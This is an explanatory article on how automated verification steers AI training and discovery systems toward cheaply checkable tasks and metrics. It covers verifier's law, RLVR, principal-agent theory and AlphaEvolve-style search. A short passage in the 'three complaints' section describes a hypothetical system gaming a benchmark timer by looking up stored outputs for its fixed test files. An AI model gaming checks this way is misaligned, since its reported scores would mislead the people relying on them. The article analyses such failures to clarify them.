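# How optimization drifts toward what is cheap and exact to verify

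## What are exact checkers, and what is the streetlight effect?

Much of recent artificial intelligence depends on scoring answers automatically. A person would be too slow to review the many thousands of designs a search program tries, or to grade a language model's answers to many maths problems during training. Engineers therefore favor problems where a short program can check whether an attempt succeeded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual ones: mathematics, code with tests, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games that end in a win or a loss.

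Critics worry that this preference for what a program can check draws effort away from work whose quality is harder to judge, some of which may matter more. They call this a streetlight effect, after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. It is hard to say in general whether they are right, partly because people use the phrase for several different complaints.

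### Verifiers, exact checkers and proxies

A verifier is anything that scores a proposed solution, such as a program, an AI model, or a person. An exact checker is a kind of verifier, a program that decides without judgment whether a stated condition holds. A proxy is the quantity a verifier scores in place of what people want.

Sudoku is the clearest example of a problem with an exact checker. A solution must have the digits 1 to 9 once each in every row, column and three-by-three box, so a checker only has to go through these 27 groups of cells and confirm that the printed clues are unchanged. Finding the solution can take a person an hour. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku to illustrate the asymmetry of verification, the gap between the effort of producing a solution and the effort of checking it. The gap is far wider for some other problems. If someone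 multiplies two 1000-digit primes, a computer can confirm the two factors in a split second, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* describes recovering them from the product as practically impossible. In sudoku, the proxy is also the same as the goal, because people only want a finished grid to obey the rules.

Software is less tidy, because a test suite can be exact and still check only part of what the programmer wants. A test suite is a collection of inputs together with the outputs that a program should give for them. Suppose a programmer writes a function that sorts lists of names, and tests it on forty lists. The suite reports pass or fail without anyone's judgment, but a pass shows only that the function is correct on those forty lists. The programmer wants a function that sorts every list, and probably also one that a colleague can read. Wei observes that test cases "with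 ample coverage" turn the tedious job of reading code into a quick check, but how far that check can be trusted depends on how much the tests cover.

The third case is Lean, a proof assistant. It combines a formal language for writing theorems and proofs with a program that checks whether each step follows by the rules of its logic. When Lean accepts a proof, a reader can believe the formal statement without trusting the author or even following the argument. But someone has to translate the theorem from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean's language, and Lean cannot detect a translation that changes the meaning. One misplaced condition in a definition can make a hard theorem trivially true, and Lean will then correctly accept the trivial proof. Lean also doesn't check whether the theorem was worth proving.

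A check can be exact even when the proxy it measures is poor. A teacher can count the words in an essay exactly and learn almost nothing about the essay. An experienced editor's opinion is inexact, but it is often much closer to what the writer needs.

### One round of search, one step of training

An automated discovery system is a program that proposes many candidate solutions, scores each with a verifier and builds on the best. Google's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. One problem Wei mentions is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. It has all five of the properties he thinks make a task easy for AI to master.

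The user supplies a description of the problem, a naive starting program that produces some legal packing, and an evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as deterministic code that runs a candidate program and gives it a numerical score. For the hexagons, it would confirm that no two overlap and that all eleven lie inside the outer one, then measure the outer hexagon and give a better score to a smaller one.

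In each round, the system draws an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt for a language model, which returns edits. The system applies these edits to the parent program to get a child program, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes, and the evaluator scores the child. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs that rank near the top go back into the database, where later rounds can build on them. The ranking also allows for some variety, so that the programs don't all converge on one idea. The loop may run thousands of times.

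*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the target of all this in one line, where $V$ is the evaluator and $p$ ranges over possible programs:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} V(p)$$

The user's description affects what the model proposes, but $V$ determines what survives, apart from the allowance for variety. A quality that nobody wrote into $V$ can still appear in the winning program, because the model happened to write that way or because the quality helps the score, but nothing in the loop protects it.

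Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of score to train a language model. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of how it trained a family of open models, introduced the name. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer and uses its predictions as the reward. In RLVR, a program computes the reward instead, for example by running unit tests or checking for an exact match with a known answer, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains.

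One step looks like this. The training set contains a maths question and its answer, say 42. The model writes eight solutions, each ending in a final answer. The verifier compares each final answer with 42 and returns a reward, which in the formulation of *CurES* (2025) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose two of the eight are correct. In a popular variant called group relative policy optimization, which *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the training program now measures each reward $R_i$ against the rest of its group:

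$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. The program adjusts the model's weights to make the two passing solutions a little more likely and the six failing ones a little less likely. A penalty term usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. If all eight had passed, or all eight had failed, every score would equal the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

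The verifier in this example checks only the last line, so a solution that reaches 42 through two errors that cancel gets the same +1.7 as a sound one. The proxy is a correct final number, and the hope is that sound reasoning is the most reliable way to reach it.

A discovery system keeps the solution it finds, while RLVR discards the solutions and keeps the altered model, in the hope that it will do better on questions outside the training set. Wei points out that it's fine for a discovery system to overfit, since there is only one problem and nobody has solved it before.

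### The man under the lamp

The joke was in print before scientists began using it. In *Joke*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) traced it to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In that version, a policeman finds a man groping around Copley Square at about midnight for a $2 bill he had lost on Atlantic Avenue. The man explains, "The light's better up here." In a 1932 version in *Boys' Life*, the searcher is a Mr. Snoop, apparently sober, who has lost five dollars. The drunk and the lamppost appear in a 1945 joke dictionary, and O'Toole guesses that the man was made drunk to explain his casual attitude to the facts. In another version, Nasreddin, the wise fool of Islamic folklore, loses a ring. O'Toole found it in a 1989 collection and cautioned that the stories about Nasreddin seem to have changed over time, so it is weak evidence that the joke is medieval.

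The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the story to research methods in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), his book on the methodology of the behavioral sciences. In his version, a drunkard looks under a lamp for a house key that he dropped some distance away. Kaplan called this fault "the principle of the drunkard's search" and thought it spoiled much of the work in behavioral science. He saw the same fault in the philosophy of behavioral science, where colleagues could admire a neat reconstruction of scientific reasoning without asking whether it helped explain how scientists reason. Farris (1968) took up the phrase in an MIT working paper, *The drunkard's search in behavioral science*. The modern name, "streetlight effect," reached a wide readership in 2010, when the journalist David Freedman used it in his book *Wrong* and in a Discover article, *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*.

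Freedman's main example is a class of drugs that steady the heartbeat. Cardiologists knew that heart-attack patients with steady heartbeats were more likely to survive, so in the 1980s they prescribed the drugs widely, and heartbeats did become steadier. By Freedman's account, the drugs were also killing about 56,000 patients a year. The measurements of heart rhythm were accurate, but rhythm was a proxy for survival, and a steadier heartbeat on these drugs did not mean a patient was more likely to survive.

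Freedman's cardiologists had picked the right subject but the wrong measure, whereas other writers use the streetlight image to discuss the choice of subject. Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, asks how the light influences what scientists choose to study. *The drunk and the lamppost*, a short page on a Cambridge computer science site, argues that nobody should pick a research area just because the light is better there.

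The man in the joke also knows he dropped the keys elsewhere, but people in real cases often don't have that knowledge. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) argues that searching under the lamp wastes time if you know the wallet is in the dark alley, but is a good way to start if you have no idea where it is, provided you are willing to move on to the alley later. Noam Chomsky has told the joke as a fair picture of science, in which scientists look where the light is because they have no other choice. A critic who invokes the streetlight effect therefore needs to show both that people are searching in the light and that there was good reason to look somewhere else.

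### Three complaints that sound alike

With exact checkers, the "streetlight effect" can mean choosing a task because it can be checked exactly, or choosing a metric for the same reason. People often confuse both with a third complaint, that AI systems cheat their tests. A single software project can show the differences among the three.

A team that maintains a file-compression library might have a test suite that checks that every file is unchanged after compression and decompression, and a timer that measures compression time to the millisecond. The team also wants the code to be easy to maintain, so that an engineer who joins in two years can change it without breaking it. Nobody has a program that measures this. Experienced engineers can give their opinions, but they sometimes disagree, and the team won't find out who was right for two years.

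The team has a discovery system and two jobs on its list: speeding up the compression routine and reorganizing the oldest part of the code, which only one person still understands. The team gives the system the compression job because its results can be scored, and keeps postponing the reorganization from one quarter to the next. The library does get faster, but the team chose the task because it could be checked. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* describes the same limit across whole sciences: discovery agents work in domains that have evaluators, while clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack cheap, clear ones.

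Now suppose the team had only the compression routine to work on and wanted it to be both fast and maintainable. The team scores each version by its measured running time and requires it to pass the tests. The system returns a routine that runs in half the time but is nine hundred lines of unrolled loops and unexplained constants. Every test passes and the timing is accurate. Here the team had the right task, but the checkable metric it chose left out maintainability.

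People can easily leave something out even when they try hard not to. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead the system to valid solutions. They could at least see when a solution was invalid and try again. The compression team's new routine is valid, so nothing would prompt the team to try again.

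*Tulu 3* contains a mild case from training. After RLVR, its 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on a set of grade-school word problems, while its average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Some other runs reached 89.4 percent on the word problems but tended to do worse on other measures. The damage was small. The chosen model's overall average rose from 64.4 to 64.8, and differences of about a point between single runs may be noise. The model did get more word problems right, so any loss elsewhere did not come from the verifier marking those answers incorrectly.

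Cheating is a different problem. The system exploits a flaw in the checker, so the score no longer reflects even the narrow thing the checker was built to measure. Suppose the timer always uses the same twenty files, and the system finds a routine that stores their compressed versions and looks them up. The timer reads close to zero, but the routine is as slow as before on any other file. Imperfect verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and training makes every wrong answer that passes more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections to the training update that allow for these errors, and reports that both improve the trained models' reasoning.

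A simple way to tell the cases apart is to imagine a perfect checker. If the team's timer drew fresh files on every run, the lookup trick would stop working, but the nine hundred lines of unrolled loops and the old code that only one person understands would remain. Corrections like those of Cai and colleagues would not help with these last two, because there is no error to correct.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims that the "only failure mode" of RLVR is a solution that passes verification without being genuinely correct. That is true if people want only correctness as the checker defines it. The streetlight effect concerns cases where they want something more, which training can fail to provide even when every solution that passed deserved to pass.

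## Why does optimization favor what is cheap to check?

Automated discovery systems and models in training both improve by trial and error, and neither can improve from an attempt that isn't scored. The resources needed to score attempts therefore limit how far they can get. In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily its results can be checked, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

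How verifiable a task is depends, for Wei, on five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Speed: a check takes a few seconds at most.
- Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the score tracks the real quality of a solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: the score ranks solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Training takes many small steps, and each one needs a fresh batch of scored attempts. Fast checks that run in parallel allow more steps. Low noise and a continuous reward make each step more useful. If people disagree about what a good solution is, it isn't clear what the score should be.

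Wei's example of a slow check is a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that is good for most people would take years. If each trial took five years, a search that needed a hundred successive rounds would take 500 years. Running many trials at once would not shorten it, because each round builds on the results of the previous one.

None of the five properties concerns the gap in difficulty between solving a problem and checking the answer, despite the essay's title. Adding two 900-digit numbers has almost no gap, since the obvious check is to do the sum again. But a lab could easily train a model on long addition, because a computer does the sum in far less than a second. A checker is more useful when the gap is wide, because it lets people recognize solutions they couldn't have produced themselves. But the check's value for training depends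 on its speed, its accuracy and the resources it takes.

People can also prepare a check in advance. Grading a competition maths problem from scratch is tedious, but an answer key makes it trivial. Only some tasks have such checks, so Wei expects "a jagged edge of intelligence," with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at the rest.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view in his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify it as a simple procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now the best predictor is whether a program can verify the result, because a model can then practice the task. To practice, the model must be able to start new attempts and make many of them efficiently, and a program must be able to reward each one. Otherwise, a skill has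 to come from generalization, where training on other things happens to improve it, or from imitating human examples, which Karpathy considers a weaker method.

His examples of verifiable tasks include maths, code and the time people spend watching videos. Viewing time meets all his conditions. A video site can measure it to the second and train a recommendation system to increase it, whether or not viewers are glad afterwards they watched.

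Karpathy (2026) qualified the idea in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an edited transcript of a talk with an AI-written summary. He now explains the jagged edge as a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care," because many tasks that a program could check aren't valuable enough for anyone to build training for them. He also describes code from AI agents that works but is bloated, brittle and full of copied passages, like the compression routine with nine hundred lines of unrolled loops. He guesses that training has no reward for aesthetics, or not a good enough one. He sees no fundamental obstacle to adding one, and thinks people can make almost everything verifiable to some extent.

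### What $10,000 of checking buys

Suppose a lab has $10,000 to spend on scoring answers. If a checker costs $0.001 per run, the lab can buy 10 million scores. If an expert charges $50 to grade an answer, the lab can buy 200 scores. The training step described earlier uses eight solutions to each question, so the same budget would cover 1.25 million questions with the checker and 25 with the expert.

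An expert's grade may carry more information than a pass or fail, but not enough to make up for having fewer grades. A pass or fail gives at most one bit, while a mark from 1 to 10 gives at most about 3.3, so 200 marks give at most about 664 bits. Written comments would add much more, but not to a training method that uses only a numerical reward.

A bad enough proxy can cancel the advantage of checking more attempts. Suppose the true quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the expert judges it perfectly, and the lab keeps the attempt with the top score. If the expert grades 200 attempts, the best will on average be about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the checker scores 10 million, the top scorer will on average be about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, but only $5.3\rho$ above it in true quality, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. The checker's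 pick is therefore better on average if $\rho$ is above roughly 0.52. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the checker's pick is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, which the lab could have matched by paying the expert to grade eleven attempts.

This calculation rests on the optimistic assumption that the proxy tracks quality as well at extreme scores as at ordinary ones. Among ordinary compression routines, the faster ones may well be better written too, but that relationship may disappear or reverse among the fastest routines a search can find.

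It also leaves out the cost of producing the attempts. If each attempt costs a cent to generate, the same $10,000 pays for about 909,000 attempts with the checker and 199 with the expert, so the checker's advantage drops from 50,000 to 1 to about 4,500 to 1. If each attempt costs $50, perhaps because an agent works on it for hours, the checker only doubles the number of attempts. A cheap checker therefore helps most when attempts are also cheap. However, longer attempts also take an expert longer to grade, which restores some of the checker's advantage.

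Someone also has to build the checker. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for AI labs, such as those that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If an environment costs $200,000, it pays for itself after replacing the $50 expert on about 4,000 answers. Hiring the expert is therefore cheaper for a project with 300 answers to grade, but building the checker is cheaper for a training run that needs millions of scores, even at a hundred times the price.

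### Paying for one activity out of two

The budget explains why a lab would choose tasks with cheap checks, but not why rewarding the checkable part of a job could make the rest of the job worse. Economists had a theory of the second effect long before RLVR. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the basic skills on standardized tests.

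In the model, the worker chooses how much effort $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ to put into each activity, at a personal cost $C(t)$. The employer receives a benefit $B(t)$, but sees only a set of noisy measurements $x$ and can pay only on those. The wage is

$$w = \alpha x + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is fixed pay and $\alpha$ is the bonus rate for measured performance. The worker then chooses the efforts that give the best pay after subtracting their cost, and in the full model also the discomfort of an uncertain income. The employer sets $\alpha$ knowing how the worker will respond.

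A simple example shows what can go wrong. A teacher splits ten hours a week between basic skills ($e_1$ hours) and reasoning ($e_2$ hours), and the value to the students is $\sqrt{e_1 e_2}$. The school can measure only basic skills, so it pays a bonus on $e_1$.

| Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | What the school measures | Value to the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
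| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Moving from an even split to nine hours on $e_1$ and one on the other activity raises the measured result by 80 percent and cuts the value by 40 percent. The bonus is highest when all ten hours go to $e_1$, where the value is zero. A smaller bonus wouldn't help if the teacher has no preference between the two activities, because even a tiny payment on $e_1$ is then reason enough to spend all ten hours there.

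Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured activity, and the worker minds only the total effort, not how it is divided, the best contract of this form pays a fixed wage and no bonus. They assume that people will do some work without extra pay, and that a worker on a fixed wage is willing to divide it as the employer prefers. They use the result to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which they can't measure. Contracts with commercial builders often do include such a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality.

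How much harm the bonus does depends on how the two activities combine. If the value were $e_1 + e_2$ instead of $\sqrt{e_1 e_2}$, every split of the ten hours would be worth 10, and the bonus would do no harm. So anyone who uses this theory to argue against exact checkers also has to make the case that the work can't do without the unchecked quality.

### A model is not a teacher

An hour that a teacher spends on spelling is gone, and nobody can spend it again on reasoning. Training a model on one task can instead make it better at another, which is called transfer. How often that happens is an empirical matter, but the multitask model has room for it. Suppose the school can measure basic skills without error and reasoning not at all, and the teacher would do some of both even without a bonus. The formula that Holmstrom and Milgrom derive for the best bonus then reduces to

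$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more work on basic skills and on reasoning, $C_{22}$ is how quickly extra work on reasoning gets harder, and $C_{12}$ is how much work on basic skills adds to the difficulty of working on reasoning. If $B_1 = B_2 = 1$ and $C_{22} = 2$, the best bonus is 0.5 when the two activities compete ($C_{12} = 1$), 1 when they are independent ($C_{12} = 0$), and 1.5 when teaching basic skills makes reasoning easier to teach ($C_{12} = -1$). Training with strong transfer resembles the last case, where the school should reward the measurable activity more because it also wants the unmeasurable one.

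Training also has no counterpart to the fixed wage. A teacher on a fixed wage will still teach, but a model that gets the same reward for every answer learns nothing. A lab that distrusts its checker therefore can't just turn off the reward and expect the neglected skills to recover. It needs some other signal, such as human examples or preferences.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory fits the people who run a lab much better than it fits the models. An engineer who spends a month building a test environment for spreadsheets can't spend that month finding out what makes an explanation clear, and money for expert graders is limited too. If a lab promotes researchers for raising benchmark scores, the theory predicts that they will neglect work that no benchmark measures, even if the models show a lot of transfer.

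Their advice on designing jobs also applies here. They find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, so that a bonus for the first doesn't draw attention away from the second. The compression team could leave the speed-up to its discovery system and ask an engineer with no speed target to reorganize the old code. But this works only when the tasks are separate, not when the team wants one routine to be both fast and easy to maintain.

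### When nobody can afford to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy. Economists who study automation have usually divided work into routine tasks, which machines can take over, and non-routine tasks, which they can't. Catalini and colleagues think the important distinction now is whether work can be measured, however difficult or prestigious it is.

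They give every task two costs. In the simpler version of their model, the cost to automate task $i$ is $c_A = i/K_C$, where a higher $i$ means a harder task and $K_C$ is the amount of computing power. The cost to verify is

$$c_H = \frac{w \cdot t_{fb}}{S}$$

where $w$ is an expert's wage, $t_{fb}$ is the time until the real outcome becomes known, and $S$ is the expert's accumulated experience. Waiting counts as a cost because the expert remains responsible for an undetected error the whole time. With a wage of $100 an hour and an $S$ of 10, verification costs $10 if the outcome is known in an hour and $87,600 if it takes a year. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a compiler error and a venture capital investment end up so far apart.

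Catalini and colleagues sort tasks into four zones by whether they are cheap to automate and whether people can afford to verify the work. Tasks that are cheap to automate fall in the safe industrial zone if verification is affordable and in the runaway risk zone if it isn't. Tasks that are expensive to automate fall in the artisan zone if verification is affordable and in the pure tacit zone if it isn't. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify.

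Catalini and colleagues use "verify" more narrowly than Wei does. Once a program can do the checking, as with a unit test, they count the check as part of the automated work. Their verification cost covers only the checking that still needs an experienced person. Wei expects AI to be weak where checking is hard, while Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use it there anyway, because plausible work costs almost nothing to produce and evaluating it is expensive. Both could easily be right, in which case people would rely on AI for some of the work it does worst.

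Output in their model depends on both kinds of labor, measurable ($L_m$) and non-measurable ($L_{nm}$):

$$L_E = L_{nm}^{\,1-a}\,L_m^{\,a}$$

With $a = 1/2$, this is the same square root as in the teacher's case. One unit of non-measurable labor and 100 units of measurable labor give 10 units of effective labor. Quadrupling the measurable labor to 400 only doubles effective labor to 20. The teacher had to take hours from reasoning to add them to basic skills, but AI adds measurable labor without reducing non-measurable labor, so output still rises, though more slowly than the amount of work done. Catalini and colleagues include only the AI labor that people can verify in this total, and treat the rest as a growing cost.

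They conclude that the measurability gap will widen, but that conclusion follows largely from their assumptions. The cost to automate falls by definition as computing power grows. The cost to verify depends on human experience, which declines in the model as AI takes over the routine work that used to train junior staff. They acknowledge that better monitoring tools can shorten the time until a mistake shows up. If those tools improved as fast as computing power grew, the gap would not have to widen. They doubt that AI systems can do the verifying, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks.

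The clearest evidence offered for this theory is that the first popular uses of generative AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. This evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that these were the first things the models could do well.

Catalini and colleagues connect their argument to two older laws about measurement. Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, and people usually quote it in Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law is that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt that number.

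Both laws concern a measure that becomes unreliable, but in the teacher's case the measure stays accurate. The school knows exactly how much work went into basic skills, and the students still end up with nothing. The multitask model therefore covers cases where the streetlight effect occurs without any cheating. Unlike the two laws, it also gives conditions for the harm, which is large if the unmeasured work is essential and competes with the measured work for effort, and small or absent if the two support each other.

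### Is verifier's law a law?

Some of Wei's claims are almost true by definition. For example, he writes that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to create a reinforcement learning environment, but such an environment is little more than a task and a way to score attempts at it.

Wei claims that ease of training is proportional to verifiability, but gives no unit for either quantity. A weaker claim, that training gets easier as the score gets faster, cheaper and more accurate, is testable. A researcher could train two copies of the same model on the same task, one with correct rewards and the other with a fifth of the rewards flipped. If both learned equally well, low noise would matter less than Wei thinks. Few people would expect that result, and the weaker claim is probably true.

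Wei's evidence for verifier's law from benchmarks is less convincing than it looks. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark would struggle to become popular unless its answers were objective and could be checked quickly, at scale and with little noise. If so, there are few popular benchmarks that are hard to verify, and we can't tell from the record whether AI does worse on them.

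"Easy to verify" also has two meanings, which Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes. Solutions to some problems, such as packing eleven hexagons, can be checked without an answer key. A competition maths problem is easy to check only with the key, because checking a bare answer without it is almost as hard as finding one. A lab that trains a model on such problems already has the answers, but it wants the model to solve new problems that have no key, and that depends on generalization. Verifier's law can explain why training on the old problems goes well, but predicting success on the new ones requires a further assumption.

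The claim that AI will solve every solvable and easily verified task has no deadline, so no failure can refute it. For example, if by 2040 AI hasn't factored the 600-digit numbers that O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* discusses, a defender of the claim can still say that it eventually will.

Wei makes one prediction with a deadline, that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years." Factoring isn't a counterexample because it lacks a continuous reward, so a wrong pair of factors doesn't show how close it is to the right pair. A counterexample would be a problem with all five properties that AI still hasn't solved in the 2030s despite serious effort. People would also need independent evidence that the problem can be solved, such as a solution someone had found and kept secret. Otherwise, a defender of the prediction could reply that the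 problem was never solvable.

The jagged edge matters most for the streetlight effect, but it is hard to test fairly because a model can improve at a verifiable task for reasons unrelated to verification. Chess, for example, is about as verifiable as a task can be, and GPT-4 played it much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributes much of the improvement to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had added to the training set, though some people took it as a sign of general progress. On his account, the model improved by imitating games, without anyone rewarding it for winning.

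A fair test would compare AI's performance on verifiable tasks with its performance on other tasks that had received similar amounts of data and money. If AI did no better on the verifiable ones, Karpathy's "labs care" would be the better explanation. Even this comparison could miss part of the effect of verifiability, since labs may have cared about some tasks because they were easy to check.

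## Which problems do automated discovery systems take on?

The problems people choose for automated discovery systems depend a lot on what kind of answer each system can give. AlphaEvolve builds objects, so it needs a problem with a score that it can improve a little at a time. Newer language models write proofs, so they can attempt almost any precisely stated question. That gives them a much wider range, but many of their proofs have not been through an exact checker.

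### Problems with a number to improve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was one of the first systems to get new results on open problems with a language model. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it found better rules for packing items into bins and built cap sets that beat the best known bounds.

The card game Set is an easy way to picture a cap set. Each of the 81 cards has four features, such as color and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, and the largest one has 20 cards.

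Mathematicians want to know how fast the size of the largest collection containing no set grows as the number of features $n$ increases. A program can't measure this directly because $n$ has no upper limit, but it can easily score one collection for one value of $n$. For every pair of cards, it works out the one card that would complete a set and checks that the collection doesn't contain it. If the collection passes, its score is the number of cards in it.

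This score does bear on the original question. A card with eight features is a pair of cards with four features each, and pairing the 20 cards in every possible way gives a cap set of 400. Repeating this shows that the largest size grows by a factor of at least $20^{1/4} \approx 2.11$ per feature. A larger cap set can raise that figure, but an upper limit on the factor requires a proof about every possible collection. In 2016, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved that the factor is below 2.76. Their proof contains no collection of cards to score, so a search for larger cap sets could not have found it.

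AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to many more problems. Its first mathematical results included faster ways to multiply matrices and a better lower bound for a kissing number, the maximum number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size. Georgiev, Tao, Gómez-Serrano and Wagner then tried it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several, including one for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. It also found the best arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though contestants also had to prove that no better arrangement exists.

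*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* cautions that AlphaEvolve is not a general solver of mathematical problems. Its designers meant it mainly for constructing objects with good numerical properties, such as one that satisfies an inequality with a good constant. It suits questions about how large, how small or how many. It can also help refute a general conjecture by finding a counterexample, but it can't show that a conjecture is true in every case.

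They spent, on average, at most a few hours setting up each problem, which let them try so many. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* needed months to find a score that led to valid solutions. The choice of problems may explain some of the difference, since a problem about the best constant in an inequality already comes with a number to improve.

Once a set of problems has a score attached, later systems tend to be tested on it too. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, was tested partly on AlphaEvolve's problems and matched or beat the reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Reusing problems makes the comparison fair, but it also gives the original selection more influence than the people who chose the problems may have intended.

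This is clear evidence that people choose problems whose solutions are easy to check, but not that they should have chosen others. Georgiev and his colleagues had a tool for constructing objects and used it for that purpose, and nothing in their list of problems shows that they gave up better ones to do so.

### Scores from a simulator

AlphaEvolve's targets outside mathematics can also be scored numerically. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists data center scheduling and circuit design among them. A scheduler decides which machine runs which job. Testing thousands of half-finished schedulers on machines that customers are using would be risky, so the practical way to score one is in a simulator that replays past jobs and measures wasted capacity.

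A simulator's scores can be as repeatable as the check on a cap set, but they prove less. A collection of cards that passes the check is a cap set. A scheduler that wastes, say, 2 percent less capacity in a simulator has done so only for the recorded jobs, on machines that behave as the simulator's programmers assumed. The improvement may disappear if next year's jobs are larger or if real machines slow down when they are nearly full. Simulated circuits and materials have the same weakness, so engineers still have to build them to find out whether they perform as simulated.

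Some systems measure more than the score they are trying to improve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a paper on code that computes on data without decrypting it, describes search methods that also track each program's length and complexity. These measures are similar to what an engineer maintaining the code would care about. But the search uses them to keep its programs varied, so it doesn't reward simplicity.

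### Choosing the problems before the checker

A system that writes proofs in Lean needs only a formal statement to prove, not a score to improve, so it can work on far more of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so nobody can turn them into a search for an object that a program can check. Such a search may also fail because the object doesn't exist. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has an earlier set of open problems that ask for such objects, and estimates that 10 to 40 percent of them are unsolvable. In Lean, a system can prove either a conjecture or its negation.

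People can end up choosing problems because their statements are already formalized in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an experiment by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements formalized in an open-source library. The agent settled nine. It tried these problems because they were in the library, and nobody had selected them for mathematical interest.

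Bloom instead started with the problems he found most interesting and difficult. He chose them from his website, which catalogs the questions of Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for posing hundreds of them. When Epoch AI published *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Bloom included a problem only if a human's solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Seventeen of his choices had no formal statement in the library, so Epoch AI had an AI system write the missing ones, which Bloom reviewed. The finished set has 68 conjectures.

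Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but the attempt cost $405 and so didn't count. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five:

| Problem | Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
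|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of $n$ whole numbers have different totals, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of $2^n$ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A graph can need infinitely many colors, however close its finite parts are to needing only two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from any $n$ numbers have far more than $\log n$ different prime factors | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
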